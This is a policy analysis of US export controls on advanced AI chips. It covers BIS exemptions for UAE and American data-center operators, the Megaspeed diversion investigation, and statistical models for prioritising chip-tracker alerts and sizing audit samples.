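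BIS justified the UAE's special treatment by citing its military partnership with the United States and its commitment to preventing diversion. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in another briefing on Mondaq (2026), links the rule to a May 2025 agreement on AI, in which the UAE reaffirmed a promise of matching investment in American AI infrastructure. Military cooperation and investment may be good reasons to sell chips to the UAE, but they are poor evidence that a particular data center will keep track of its chips. They could also make it harder to remove an exempt company that loses chips, because removal would become a diplomatic matter.

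### The exclusion for American companies

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used a broader test in its November rule. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a license for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS considers to have a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Secretary of Commerce can add countries to this list.

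The requirement does not apply to chips for companies headquartered in the United States or with an ultimate parent headquartered there, "provided certain reporting requirements are met". These companies need no prior approval. The published conditions do not appear to set a minimum size, age or compliance record, so a cloud company founded last month could qualify alongside Microsoft. The EU's new customs code, by contrast, treats companies less than three years old as potentially riskier.

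Other buyers need a license. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), BIS will decide each application on its merits, considering US national security and foreign policy, how well the host country enforces its export controls, and how much it cooperates with BIS. A Singaporean operator can improve its own records but has little influence over its government's export controls.

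Suppose an American company and a Singaporean company build identical data centers in Johor, Malaysia, and hire local technicians through the same agency. BIS reviews the Singaporean company's application and can attach conditions before it receives any chips, but the American company is exempt from that review. BIS might then know less about the American company's site, so it would be odd to also give that site's alerts lower priority.

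The November exclusion also requires fewer parties to qualify than the UAE rule does. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes it as covering American "ultimate consignees or end users", whereas the UAE rule requires both the final recipient and all end users to be on its list. Read literally, the November wording might exempt a Malaysian company that receives and houses chips for an American user. The technicians with access to the racks would then work for a company that was exempt only because its user was American. BIS is taking comments on the rule until 19 January 2027 and could clarify the wording.

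The exclusion for US operators leaves other export controls in place, including the rule's new limits on renting computing power to Chinese companies, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026).

### The monthly reports

The company that exports, re-exports or transfers the chips has to file the reports. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) assigns this duty to American recipients in its opening summary but to the exporter in its detailed account, which agrees with Morrison Foerster and A&O Shearman. If a server maker ships machines to Google's site in Malaysia, it reports the sale. Google has to report only if it exports or transfers the chips itself.

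Each report covers a month's transactions and is due by the first business day of the next month. According to the National Law Review, it must contain:

- the parties to the transaction and their ultimate parents;
- the final destination and any additional end users;
- the product's name, model number and export-control category;
- its total processing performance (TPP);
- the quantity and the transaction date.

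The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) learns of a shipment only after it has happened. The report for a shipment made on 1 December 2026 is due on 4 January 2027, 34 days later. BIS (2026) warns on its submissions web page that the reporting instructions may change.

The supplier's reports would give investigators a count of delivered chips to compare with the number that respond to the tracker. Suppose an American company's Malaysian sites received 20,000 chips of one model over a year, according to the reports, but only 19,900 respond. The other 100 would need an explanation, even if the operator had never entered them in its own inventory. The supplier's count is a valuable outside check because the supplier has less reason than the operator to hide a missing chip.

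But the list of required contents does not mention serial numbers, so the reports alone could not identify the 100 chips. The reports also do not cover a chip's movements after delivery unless it changes hands in a way that counts as a new transaction. US export rules define a transfer within a country as a change of end use or end user, so an operator that moves chips between two of its own Malaysian buildings would normally have nothing to report, although a tracker would register the move. BIS could fix much of this by asking suppliers for serial numbers and operators for a yearly count.

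The exclusion depends on the reports, so a shipment would need a license if the supplier failed to file. This could penalize an American operator for its supplier's mistake but not for its own. An operator would also stop qualifying for new shipments if neither it nor its ultimate parent was still headquartered in the United States. The law firms' accounts mention no other way to lose the exclusion, such as failing an audit or being unable to account for a certain number of chips. BIS could still use its general powers against an offender, for example by fining it or denying it export privileges.

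A trusted tier for chip operators would need a more direct link between conduct and status. If an operator could lose its trusted status only by filing paperwork late, the risk of losing it would give the operator no extra reason to look after its chips.

### "Trusted United States persons" in Congress

Lawmakers have proposed exempting American companies only if they also meet security and audit conditions. The GAIN AI Act and the AI OVERWATCH Act both included special treatment for companies that qualify as a "trusted United States person".

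The main purpose of the GAIN AI Act, from Republican Senator Jim Banks and Democratic Senator Elizabeth Warren, was to make chip companies serve American buyers before selling abroad. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reports that the idea had support in both parties but that Nvidia opposed it. The Senate passed the act in October 2025 as part of the annual defense bill. Negotiators later dropped it amid White House opposition, according to Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026).

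Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act. It would require export licenses for chips above one performance threshold and ban the export of chips above a higher one to countries of concern. Congress could block individual licenses by joint resolution, much as it can with major arms sales. The committee approved the bill on 21 January 2026 by 42 votes to 2, with one member voting present. David Sacks, then the White House's special adviser on AI, opposed it, endorsing a post that said it would limit the president's control over chip exports.

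The dispute over both bills was mainly about sales to China and who should control those sales, so opposition to the bills is weak evidence of opposition to their exemptions for trusted companies. The AI OVERWATCH Act does not appear to have become law. A new Congress takes office in January 2027, with Democrats in control of both chambers, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Wants To Ban Us Firms From Building Overseas Data Centres* (2026). Bills not passed by then will lapse, and supporters would have to reintroduce them.

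An audit condition would improve on the November exclusion, but its value depends on what the auditor checks. The yearly attestation in the Data Center VEU guidelines required no chip count, so a company with good security could have passed it even with many chips missing. To support lower alert priority, the auditor would need to do random chip counts and test a sample of the operator's explanations for missing chips. The auditor should also report directly to BIS, because an operator that pays for the audit and controls who sees it can hide a bad result.

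### What each exemption rests on

The exemptions in force mostly depend on a company's identity, and the audit conditions exist only in bills:

| Exemption | Main basis | Check on the company | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight US companies in the UAE | A named list | No regular check announced with the list | BIS amends the list |
| UAE government agencies | Being part of the government | No regular check announced with the list | BIS amends the list |
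| G42 and Core42 | A named list, for 270 days | BIS review, if they apply to stay | It expires unless they become US companies or BIS approves them |
| New applicants in the UAE | Compliance record and ability, with US policy interests | BIS review before approval | BIS amends the list |
| US companies in the five countries | Headquarters | Suppliers' monthly sales reports | The supplier fails to report, or neither the company nor its ultimate parent still has US headquarters |
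| Trusted United States persons (proposed) | Nationality, security and audits | Audits | Presumably, the company fails the conditions |

Headquarters is the easiest of these tests to apply, since officials can usually check it in corporate records. It also covers every qualifying company, including any BIS doesn't know about. A named list lets officials consider each company before adding it, but it may favor the best-known ones. The UAE list, for example, names eight American companies but leaves out CoreWeave, whose main business is renting out GPUs.

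A company's compliance record is better evidence than its name or headquarters because it concerns what the company has done. But a record takes years to build, and BIS will have little information on any operator whose earlier shipments it did not check. An audit can assess a new operator and detect declining compliance at an established one, but it costs money and requires access to the site.

The choice offered to G42 and Core42 shows how different these tests are. If they apply, BIS would examine their compliance. If they instead restructure as US companies, they might avoid that examination. Restructuring would put them more firmly under American law, which matters, but the data center in Abu Dhabi could run exactly as before, with the same technicians and chips.

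### The argument for trusting American operators

An American company is easier to investigate and punish than a foreign one because its executives, bank accounts and many of its records are in the United States, where officials can question people and enforce court orders. Against a foreign operator, BIS often has to rely on cutting off supplies or pressuring the host government. Under the November rule, countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions and tighter chip controls, which could hurt many companies that had done nothing wrong.

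BIS already treats the location of a company's headquarters as a sign of risk. Since November 2023, it has required licenses for advanced chips going to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a US arms-embargoed country such as China. The requirement applies wherever the company's data center is, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS clarifies export licensing requirement for advanced computing items*. BIS's rationale is that a parent company, or the government with power over it, can direct what happens to the chips.

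The location of a company's headquarters is a better reason for suspicion than for trust. The Chinese government can order a Chinese company to hand over chips, so having headquarters in China is itself a risk. The US government can mainly punish an American company after something has gone wrong, and it has to find out first.

A large company can also pay a fine that would bankrupt a small one. US law allows civil fines of up to twice the value of an illegal transaction. If an operator diverted 1,000 chips worth $30,000 each for a profit of $10 million, the maximum fine would be $60 million. With a 20% chance of being caught, the expected fine would be $12 million, which is more than the profit. A small company with only $5 million to lose would face an expected loss of $1 million, so the same fine would barely deter it.

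Lower alert priority would weaken this deterrent. If it cut the large company's chance of being caught from 20% to 10%, the expected fine would fall to $6 million, less than the profit. In that case, lowering the company's alert priority because it can pay a large fine would remove part of the reason to trust it.

Reputation makes up for some of this. A hyperscaler (a company that runs very large cloud data centers, such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft) sells to banks, hospitals and governments. If it were proven to have smuggled chips to China, it could lose contracts worth far more than $10 million and access to chips it needs for its main business, so its top managers are unlikely to approve a diversion. The threat of such losses gives much less assurance about a small American cloud company with few customers and large debts, but the November exclusion treats the two alike.

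### Subsidiaries, local staff and competitors

The people best placed to remove a chip rarely work at headquarters. Both 2026 rules extend an American parent's status to its foreign subsidiaries, whose employees are subject to local law and may answer to local managers. Many data centers also depend on outside guards, repair firms and landlords. A technician who sells 20 chips for $600,000 may make more than many years' salary, while other people bear most of the damage to the company's reputation.

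US officials also have less legal authority at an overseas site. They can demand records from the American parent company, but they may need the host government's permission to enter the building, and local privacy or secrecy laws may delay access to staff files or camera footage. Although the parent can order its subsidiary to cooperate, it cannot give a BIS officer the right to inspect a nearby warehouse owned by someone else.

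An American headquarters makes deliberate diversion by the company less likely, but it gives little evidence of whether theft or poor inventory control has occurred. Any of the three could explain a silent chip. An investigator who gave the alert lower priority because the operator was American would be relying on evidence about the executives when the more likely culprit was an employee. Evidence about the site, such as recent random counts and tight control over repairs, bears on all three possibilities and could justify lower priority for an operator of any nationality.

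The exclusion also gives American companies a commercial advantage. A Malaysian or Singaporean cloud company must wait for a license, while its American competitor can take delivery at once. Nvidia's requirement that neoclouds outside the United States install its tracking tool also burdens foreign operators. When BIS withdrew VEU status from the Korean-owned chip plants in 2025, it complained that a few foreign companies had a privilege that American-owned plants lacked. Foreign cloud companies can make the same complaint about the exclusion for American companies.

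This could harm enforcement as well as competition. A foreign operator has less reason to spend money on better records if they cannot earn it the exclusion, and a host government may be less willing to help American inspectors if it thinks the rules protect American business. The UAE rule is better in this respect because local companies can apply and their compliance counts.

The security argument for accepting some of this unfairness is that the United States keeps more influence over who uses advanced chips if American companies run more of the world's data centers. But the government has not settled on that goal. On 20 November 2026, the day after the exclusion took effect, President Trump threatened "a tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centers abroad (Rainey, 2026, *Trump Defends Data Centers, Threatens to Tax Companies*). He said he had not yet discussed the idea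 with his staff, and he gave no details.

If the tax came into force, it would discourage the same overseas projects that the exclusion makes easier. Even the threat of it gives operators reason to doubt that their exemption will last, so they may hesitate to pay for audits or better security to keep it. A tier based on chip counts would be less exposed to such reversals than one based on nationality, because whether chips are missing doesn't depend on the president's view of overseas data centers.

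## Checks on a large cloud customer: the Megaspeed case

A chip count is better evidence than a company's nationality, but it shows only whether the chips are still there. Megaspeed, a neocloud based in Singapore, bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia hardware for data centers in Malaysia and Indonesia. BIS officials and Nvidia both inspected its operations, but American, Singaporean and Malaysian authorities are still investigating the company, partly because none of them has publicly established where all the hardware went.

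Megaspeed does not appear to have held a formal trusted status with any government, and it was not among the five companies on BIS's VEU list in May 2026. It called itself an Nvidia cloud partner, according to UA.News' *US investigates Megaspeed over suspected Nvidia chip smuggling to China*, but that is a commercial relationship.

### Ownership and purchases

The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* reported in October 2025 that Megaspeed began in 2023 as an offshoot of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company. Nvidia told the newspaper that it had looked into Megaspeed and found a Singapore headquarters and no Chinese shareholders.

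Server makers that sell Nvidia systems at scale must show that customers such as Megaspeed have three years of corporate records and are not majority-owned by Chinese nationals, according to NDTV's (2026) summary of Financial Times reporting. Alice Huang, who became Megaspeed's chief executive, bought an existing Singapore company from the 7Road group and renamed it, according to the same summary. A company's buyer also gets its records, so requiring a minimum age does little to vet the people now in charge.

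Shareholding records can also miss influence that comes from loans or revenue. According to UA.News, the Financial Times reported that Alibaba, the Chinese technology group, lent Megaspeed money through subsidiaries in June 2024 and was its largest customer. A lender that also provides much of a company's revenue has influence over it, but this does not show that Alibaba directed Megaspeed.

Even Huang's formal position was unclear, and an official who relied on the list of directors would have missed her. She was a director only from March to November 2023, according to The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences* (2026). Yet US officials interviewed her as chief executive in June 2025, and HeadTopics' *Singapore bars Alice Huang, linked to Nvidia CEO, since February* (2026) reports that Singapore regarded her as "one of the key controllers"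 of Megaspeed during its investigation.

Estimates of Megaspeed's purchases depend on the period and subsidiary covered. The New York Times put them at about $2 billion within roughly a year. Trade data cited by the Financial Times show that its Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, imported $4.6 billion of hardware from a US-based server maker between December 2024 and December 2025. NDTV's *Months Before Nvidia Row, US Urged Indonesia To Raid Megaspeed Unit* (2026) cites shipping records, reviewed by Reuters, showing that the Indonesian subsidiary also imported Nvidia hardware, including H100 processors. These figures may overlap, so adding them could count some purchases twice.

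### Findings, allegations and denials

No authority has announced charges against Megaspeed. The US Commerce and Justice Departments described their investigation in a joint statement dated 16 November 2026. They did not identify any specific rule the company might have broken or any particular items, according to The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026). In the last full week of November, Commerce put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist, according to Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia Pares Gains As Report Traces Shipment Of Restricted AI Blackwell Chips* (2026). Officials can blacklist a company because of the risk it poses, without proving a crime in court.

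Singapore's police found insufficient evidence that Huang had committed offences over possible false declarations about servers, but gave her a stern warning because they assessed that she had provided inaccurate information to play down her role. They are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people. Singapore has charged six other companies over server purchases, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*.

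Malaysia is investigating whether Megaspeed's subsidiary Speedmatrix re-exported chips it had imported. The Korea Times' *Malaysia probes Megaspeed subsidiary over possible AI chip diversion* (2026) reports that the trade ministry said Speedmatrix "has never been cleared" of wrongdoing. The prime minister said there was no evidence that the hardware had left the country, which doesn't necessarily contradict the ministry, since the investigation is unfinished.

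The claims that chips reached China through Megaspeed come mainly from unnamed sources. An Indonesian official told The Straits Times that investigators believed much of the hardware had gone to China through Indonesia (*Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary*, 2026). Megaspeed said in December 2025 that there was no evidence of illegal transfers, and Nvidia said its internal review had found none.

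| Date | Event | Who gives the account |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Commerce opens its investigation | US departments, in The Legal 500 |
| September 2024 | A BIS official visits a Malaysian data center and finds chips still in boxes | Unnamed sources, in The New York Times |
| February 2025 | Singapore police and customs begin a separate investigation | Singapore's home affairs ministry, in The Straits Times |
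| May 2025 | Commerce asks Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales | US departments |
| June 2025 | Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its "no sell" list; BIS checks the company in Singapore on 24 June | US departments and Singapore's ministry |
| December 2025 | Nvidia reports no evidence of diversion; Megaspeed denies wrongdoing | The companies, in UA.News |
| Early 2026 | Indonesian police find server racks but no GPUs | One unnamed official, in The Straits Times |
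| February 2026 | Singapore police reach their conclusion about Huang | Singapore's ministry |
| 12 November 2026 | Megaspeed announces that a US law firm will count its GPUs | Megaspeed, in Tom's Hardware |
| 13 November 2026 | Malaysia announces its investigation of Speedmatrix | Malaysia's trade ministry, in The Korea Times |
| Late November 2026 | Commerce blacklists Megaspeed | Freedom Bunker |

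### What inspectors could have established

A physical count can reveal physical diversion by comparing the chips in a building with the chips that should be there, ideally by serial number. Checking who controls the operator requires share registers, loan agreements and evidence of who gives the orders. Checking who is renting the chips requires contracts, payments and account logs.

An operator could account for every chip and still be breaking the rules. For example, if Megaspeed's ultimate parent were headquartered in China, a chip in a Malaysian rack could have lacked the required license even if it had never left that rack.

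BIS's site visits are mainly physical checks. Axelrod (2023), testifying to Congress for the agency, defined end-use checks as "physical inspections of exports" to see whether they comply with the rules. Inspectors can also ask for documents and interview managers, as they did at Megaspeed, but those methods depend more on the company's honesty.

On the 2024 visit to Malaysia, officials worried that someone would ship the boxed chips elsewhere after the inspection, according to The New York Times. They also suspected that some chips had already gone to China but had no firm proof. Chips can be in boxes for innocent reasons, since a new data center may receive them before it has the power or cabling to run them. A count would have recorded the chips as present that day. A second visit after the planned installation date would have revealed more, but the public accounts mention no return visit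 by BIS to that site.

Boxed chips are also hard to track. A chip without power cannot respond to a landmark server, so the lack of a response doesn't show whether it is in a warehouse in Johor or in Shenzhen. An operator could give each shipment an installation date, and chips that still weren't responding after that date would trigger an alert. Letting a trusted operator extend the date without an inspection would give a smuggler more time before an alert.

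The June 2025 check took place in Singapore, where there may have been few chips to count. According to the home affairs ministry, the companies under investigation there had sent servers through Singapore to Malaysia without bringing them into the local market. The New York Times found only two employees at Megaspeed's Singapore office on a weekday that autumn. The inspectors could question Huang and examine records, but the US departments have not disclosed the results.

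Nvidia spot-checked Megaspeed's sites in Southeast Asia several times during 2025, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Bain Capital's data centre unit cuts ties with Nvidia buyer* (2026). It had also reportedly asked the server makers Dell and Super Micro to confirm that customers in the region still had the servers they had bought (Fortune, *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments*, 2025). Such checks can show whether a customer still has its servers, but they would not identify Megaspeed's ultimate owner or its tenants.

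Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed months before it gave reassurances about the company in October and December 2025. A supplier can drop a risky customer without proof of diversion, so the reassurances were consistent with that decision. But anyone who heard only that Nvidia had found no evidence would have thought it trusted Megaspeed more than the decision suggested. An agency that uses a supplier's opinion to vet an operator should also ask whether the supplier is still willing to sell to that operator.

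The official quoted by The Straits Times said the racks in the Indonesian search appeared never to have been unpacked or used. If so, the chips were probably never installed there, and the next step would be to find out where the suppliers had delivered them. NDTV's summary of the Financial Times investigation can mislead on this point because it describes racks "stripped" of their GPUs, which implies that someone removed them.

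A count also goes out of date. In February 2026, Bridge Data Centres, a Bain Capital company and one of Asia's largest data center operators, told lenders it had given all 68.4 megawatts of capacity set aside for Megaspeed to another customer. Nvidia would not tell Bloomberg whether it knew about the change. Any Megaspeed chips in that building presumably had to move, and an investigator with only a 2025 inspection report would not have known to look for them.

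Inspections can also be staged. In a separate case, US prosecutors alleged that sham inspections helped mislead American authorities about where Nvidia chips were going, according to Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Announces Shutdown Of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025).

### Matching deliveries to chips

Some of the most useful warnings about Megaspeed came from comparing records. US officials noticed the company was importing more chips than its disclosed data centers seemed able to hold, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's biggest SEA customer exposes the limits of US AI export controls*.

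If each chip needs 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling, the 68.4 megawatts at Bridge could run 34,200 chips. A company that had imported 60,000 chips and had disclosed no other space would have to explain the remaining 25,800. This comparison cannot prove diversion, because the chips might be in storage or at an undisclosed site, but inspectors would know how many chips to ask about before they enter a building.

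On 9 November 2026, Bloomberg reported a gap of about 50,000 chips between shipments to Megaspeed and what Nvidia had reported to the US government, according to LB.ua's *Bloomberg* (2026). The chips are not necessarily missing, because Nvidia sells many chips through server makers and may not have had complete records of where they went. The monthly reports that BIS now requires from exporters to American companies would help with this problem, especially if BIS extended them to all buyers.

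Serial numbers can connect a chip found in the wrong place to its original buyer. In late November, Bloomberg found loan documents in which a Shanghai company had pledged a rack of 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips as collateral. Bloomberg entered the rack's serial number in a public warranty database and found that Gigabyte had made it, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*. Gigabyte would not name its customer. The Shanghai company has confirmed that it provides services to Megaspeed, but Bloomberg has no evidence that Megaspeed sent the rack there.

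A registry linking serial numbers to buyers would have let investigators identify the buyer immediately. Without one, they cannot explain the route to China even when they know where a rack is.

### What carries over to vetted fleets

Several of the problems in the Megaspeed case would also arise in a trusted tier, although the case is not a failure of one, since no agency had formally lowered its scrutiny of the company. The case also cannot be used to estimate how often vetted operators lose chips, because it involves a single company that drew attention by looking suspicious.

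Speedmatrix was a tenant in Malaysian data centers. If a tier gave a building trusted status, alerts from every chip inside might get lower priority, including chips belonging to a tenant under investigation. A landlord can confirm who entered a hall and how much power the hall used, but may have no right to open a tenant's racks. This is another reason to vet the chips' owner as well as the building's operator.

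Removing a company's status also has to cover its affiliates. RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026) reports that Chris McGuire, a China technology expert at the Council on Foreign Relations, said Megaspeed kept buying chips after Nvidia put it on the no-sell list, and asked whether the ban covered its subsidiaries. Nvidia told the Financial Times that it had blocked Megaspeed "and a subsidiary" in 2025. The published quotation does not name the subsidiary. Nvidia also said it refuses sales by server makers when they identify Megaspeed as the customer, so the ban depends on server makers disclosing that.

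The trade data on Speedmatrix run to December 2025 but do not show how much hardware arrived after the June ban. However, the New York Times reported in October that Megaspeed had placed no recent orders. Delivery dates and the buyer's name on each order could settle the matter.

The authorities were also slow to act, blacklisting Megaspeed more than two years after the Malaysian visit. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that four agencies had wanted the company blacklisted for months but that Commerce controlled the decision, RedState reports. An agency running a trusted-operator tier could act much sooner, by suspending the lower priority given to a company's alerts when it opened a serious inquiry. Officials would need less evidence for this than for a blacklisting, because an innocent operator would face more questions but could keep its chips running.

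Location tracking would have been most useful when the hardware crossed borders. In March 2025, Singapore's home affairs minister said his government had "no visibility beyond our borders" and had asked Malaysia and the United States for information, according to CNA's *Probe on Nvidia exports*. Malaysia has required permits to re-export advanced American chips since July 2025 and never granted one to Speedmatrix, a Megaspeed subsidiary, according to Știrile ProTV's *Malaezia anchetează o filială Megaspeed, client Nvidia, suspectată de deturnarea cipurilor AI*. If one of Speedmatrix's chips had left Malaysia after the rule took effect and then reported a location abroad, investigators would have had a clear violation to pursue.

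The same tracker would not have detected Chinese companies renting Megaspeed's chips remotely, though such rentals were not necessarily illegal before BIS restricted remote access in November 2026.

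## How large a discount vetting, audits and revocation can support

How far an agency can lower the priority of a vetted operator's alerts depends on how much less likely those alerts are to be real than other operators' alerts. Public figures for AI chips are hard to find, so any calculation has to start from assumed rates. An agency can still work out how large a discount a given difference would justify, and how many checks it would take to prove the difference exists.

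### What an operator's status changes

Suppose 1 in 100 alerts from ordinary operators involves a diverted chip, compared with 1 in 10,000 from vetted operators. Investigators who opened 10,000 alerts from each group would expect to find 100 diverted chips among the ordinary operators and one among the vetted operators.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in light of evidence, separates the operator's status from the content of the alert:

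odds that this alert is real = odds for the operator's alerts in general × strength of the evidence in this alert

The strength of the evidence is how many times more likely the reading is if someone diverted the chip than if the cause is harmless. The operator's status affects only the odds of diversion before anyone looks at the details, which are 1 to 99 for an ordinary operator's alert and 1 to 9,999 for a vetted operator's.

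The share of a vetted operator's alerts that are real can be as low as 1 in 10,000 either because diversion is rare or because false alarms are common. Suppose an ordinary fleet produces 10,000 alerts a year, of which 100 are real. Vetted fleet A also produces 10,000 alerts, but only one is real because diversion there is 100 times rarer. Vetted fleet B loses 100 chips a year, as many as the ordinary fleet, but its technicians swap so many boards that it produces a million alerts.

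An hour of investigation finds equally little at A and B, but an agency that ignored every alert would miss one diverted chip a year at A and 100 at B. Fleet A therefore has a good case for a discount, while B needs a more reliable tracker or software that matches its alerts with repair tickets. If the agency gave B a discount anyway, a dishonest operator could get the same discount by unplugging cables to trigger false alerts. The agency should therefore consider how many chips an operator loses per 100,000, as well as what share of its alerts are real.

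### The square-root rule

If vetted operators' alerts are 100 times less likely to be real, checking them 100 times less often can be no better than checking all operators' alerts equally often, according to William Press's *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors* (2009).

Press imagined one offender in a large population, and a screener who knows each person's probability of being the offender. The screener picks people at random and keeps no record of who has already passed, much as at airport checkpoints. If the offender has a chance *q* of being picked each time, finding them takes 1/*q* checks on average. The screener doesn't know who the offender is, so Press weighted this figure by each person's probability *p* and added up the results:

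average number of checks = sum of *p*/*q* over everyone

This total is smallest when each *q* is proportional to the square root of *p*, so for a 100-fold difference in probability, the best difference in checking is tenfold.

Suppose exactly one of 2,000 alerts is real. Half the alerts come from ordinary operators, and each of those is 100 times as likely to be the real one as an alert from a vetted operator. Investigators who picked alerts uniformly at random would need 2,000 checks on average. If they picked each ordinary alert 100 times as often as each vetted one, they would still need 2,000, because they would keep reopening the same harmless ordinary alerts. Picking ordinary alerts ten times as often would reduce the average to about 1,200. Discover magazine used the same 100-fold ratio to explain the result.

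Under these assumptions, investigators who open every ordinary alert should open one in ten of the alerts from vetted operators. A tenfold difference in risk would support only about a threefold discount.

The discount shrinks further if investigators are less likely to recognize a diversion when they check a vetted operator. Press showed that checks should then be proportional to the square root of *p*/*s*, where *s* is the chance that investigators recognize the offender when they check it. Suppose they always recognize a diversion at an ordinary operator but only a quarter of the time at a vetted one, because its staff write more convincing explanations. The tenfold discount then falls to fivefold.

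### How well the rule fits alerts

*Information Weighted Sampling for Detecting Rare Items in Finite Populations* (Hoogstrate and Klaassen, 2013) explains that results like Press's assume there is exactly one offender and the searcher knows every probability exactly. The square-root rule also requires that the searcher cannot put the items in order and may pick the same one more than once.

Alerts don't fit that last condition, because investigators can list them and close each one once. Hoogstrate and Klaassen show that a searcher who can do this, and who never overlooks the offender, should start with the most likely item and work down. In the example with 2,000 alerts, this takes about 510 checks on average, less than half as many as the square-root rule needs.

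In *Enhanced Security Checks at Airports*, the statistician Xiao-Li Meng (2012) also objected to Press's goal. A terrorist boards a plane with a bomb only once, so airports should minimize the chance that he gets through, not the average number of checks before they find him. In Meng's example, staff can check 220 of 880 passengers. The terrorist escapes 15% of the time if staff first check the passengers most likely to be terrorists, about 34% under the square-root rule, and 75% under uniform random checks.

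In the earlier chip-tier example, investigators can close 60 alerts a day, while ordinary operators produce 70 and a trusted operator produces 100. If we assume that 1 in 100 alerts from ordinary operators is real, and 1 in 10,000 from the trusted operator, then about 259 alerts a year are real, and all but four come from ordinary operators.

| Rule for 60 checks a day | Ordinary alerts opened | Trusted alerts opened | Real alerts opened per year |
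|---|---|---|---|
| Same rate for everyone | 25 of 70 | 35 of 100 | 91 |
| Square root | 52.5 of 70 | 7.5 of 100 | 192 |
| Likeliest first | 60 of 70 | 0 of 100 | 219 |

Checking the alerts most likely to involve diversion first finds 27 more diverted chips a year than the square-root rule. This is a strong argument for putting trusted operators at the back of the queue, if the assumed rates are right and stay the same. But the trusted operator then faces no checks, so the agency would never find out if it was wrong about that operator.

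The case for strict ranking is also weaker when investigators have repeated chances to catch an operator. They may have only one good chance to stop a particular chip before it crosses a border, but they have many chances to catch an operator that diverts a few chips every month. Meng found that as the number of screening rounds grows, the best strategy approaches checking everyone at the same rate. Ranking is therefore better suited to sorting each day's alerts than to supervising an operator over several years.

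The discount should also depend on staffing. Press's formula can produce probabilities above 100%. Meng corrected it so that the screener checks the riskiest people with certainty and spreads the remaining checks over everyone else. With 90 checks a day, investigators would open all 70 ordinary alerts and 20 of the trusted operator's 100. The discount would be fivefold, even though the difference in risk is still 100-fold.

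### How smugglers would respond

All these rules treat the probabilities as fixed, but smugglers can choose where to steal. *Securing the Containerized Supply Chain* (Bakshi and Gans, 2010) models CTPAT as a game in which CBP sets its inspection and audit rates, companies decide whether to join, and terrorists then choose the containers that offer the best chance of success. In such a game, an agency may grant a discount because members are low-risk, and the discount can then raise that risk.

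Suppose thieves get a chip out of an ordinary data center in 60% of attempts. If investigators open every alert, they recover half of the stolen chips, so 30% of attempts succeed. A vetted data center has better guards, so thieves get a chip out in only 40% of attempts, and 20% succeed if investigators open every alert.

If investigators open only one in ten of the vetted site's alerts, they recover 5% of the chips that leave, and the thief's chance of success rises to 38%, making the vetted site a better target than the ordinary one. Investigators would have to open half of its alerts to bring that chance back down to 30%, so the largest safe discount is twofold, even if the site has a clean history. They could leave all of its alerts unopened without making it the better target only if its guards let through 30% of attempts or fewer.

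This calculation assumes that thieves know about the discount and can choose freely between sites. Many can't, because a technician can steal only from the building where he works. But a smuggling network looking for a technician to bribe could well choose one at a trusted operator, especially if the agency publishes its list of trusted operators.

Members can also cut back on security after joining. Bakshi and Gans conclude that CBP therefore has to audit them, and in their model CBP imposes the highest penalty allowed on a member that fails to comply. They also find that CBP might inspect nonmembers more often than security requires, because the delays push nonmembers to join. A chip agency should avoid this, since every unnecessary check on an ordinary operator takes time it could spend on a real alert.

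### What a clean audit proves

Under the square-root rule, an agency would need evidence that a vetted operator's alerts are 100 times less likely to be real to justify a tenfold discount. A physical count can provide some of that evidence, but a small sample provides less than one might expect.

Suppose an inspector picks 300 chips at random from a registry of 100,000 and looks for each serial number. If 1,000 chips are missing, each pick has a 99% chance of being present, and the chance that all 300 are present is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The inspector therefore finds at least one gap 95% of the time. With fewer missing chips, the odds worsen quickly:

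| Chips missing from 100,000 | Chance that a sample of 300 finds a gap | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 95% | 300 |
| 100 | 26% | 2,950 |
| 10 | 3% | 26,000 |

Even if the inspector finds all 300 chips, the operator could still have lost 1% of its fleet, because a fleet with that share missing would pass the test one time in 20. As a rule of thumb, the highest loss rate still plausible at 95% confidence after a clean sample is three divided by the sample size. At $30,000 each, 1,000 missing chips would be worth $30 million. A sample of 300 is therefore likely to detect large-scale diversion but could easily miss chips diverted a few at a time.

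Fleet size hardly affects this percentage. For an operator with a million chips, 300 clean checks are still consistent with a rate of 1%, or 10,000 chips. An agency that uses the same sample size for every operator could therefore miss larger losses at larger companies, and the largest are probably the first it would admit to a trusted tier.

The inspector must also choose the sample, because a dishonest operator would steer it away from missing chips. *Confidence in the dynamic spread of epidemics under biased sampling conditions*, which calculates how many tests it takes to find infected people, includes a factor for the opposite bias, because testing reaches people with symptoms more often than others. If the operator made missing chips only a tenth as likely to be sampled, 1,000 missing chips would be as hard to find as 100 would be in an unbiased sample, and the chance of finding at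 least one would drop from 95% to 26%.

The same arithmetic applies to random checks of alerts. If 1 in 100 ordinary alerts is real, clean checks at a vetted operator would support these discounts:

| Random alerts checked, all harmless | Highest plausible share of real alerts | Discount under the square-root rule |
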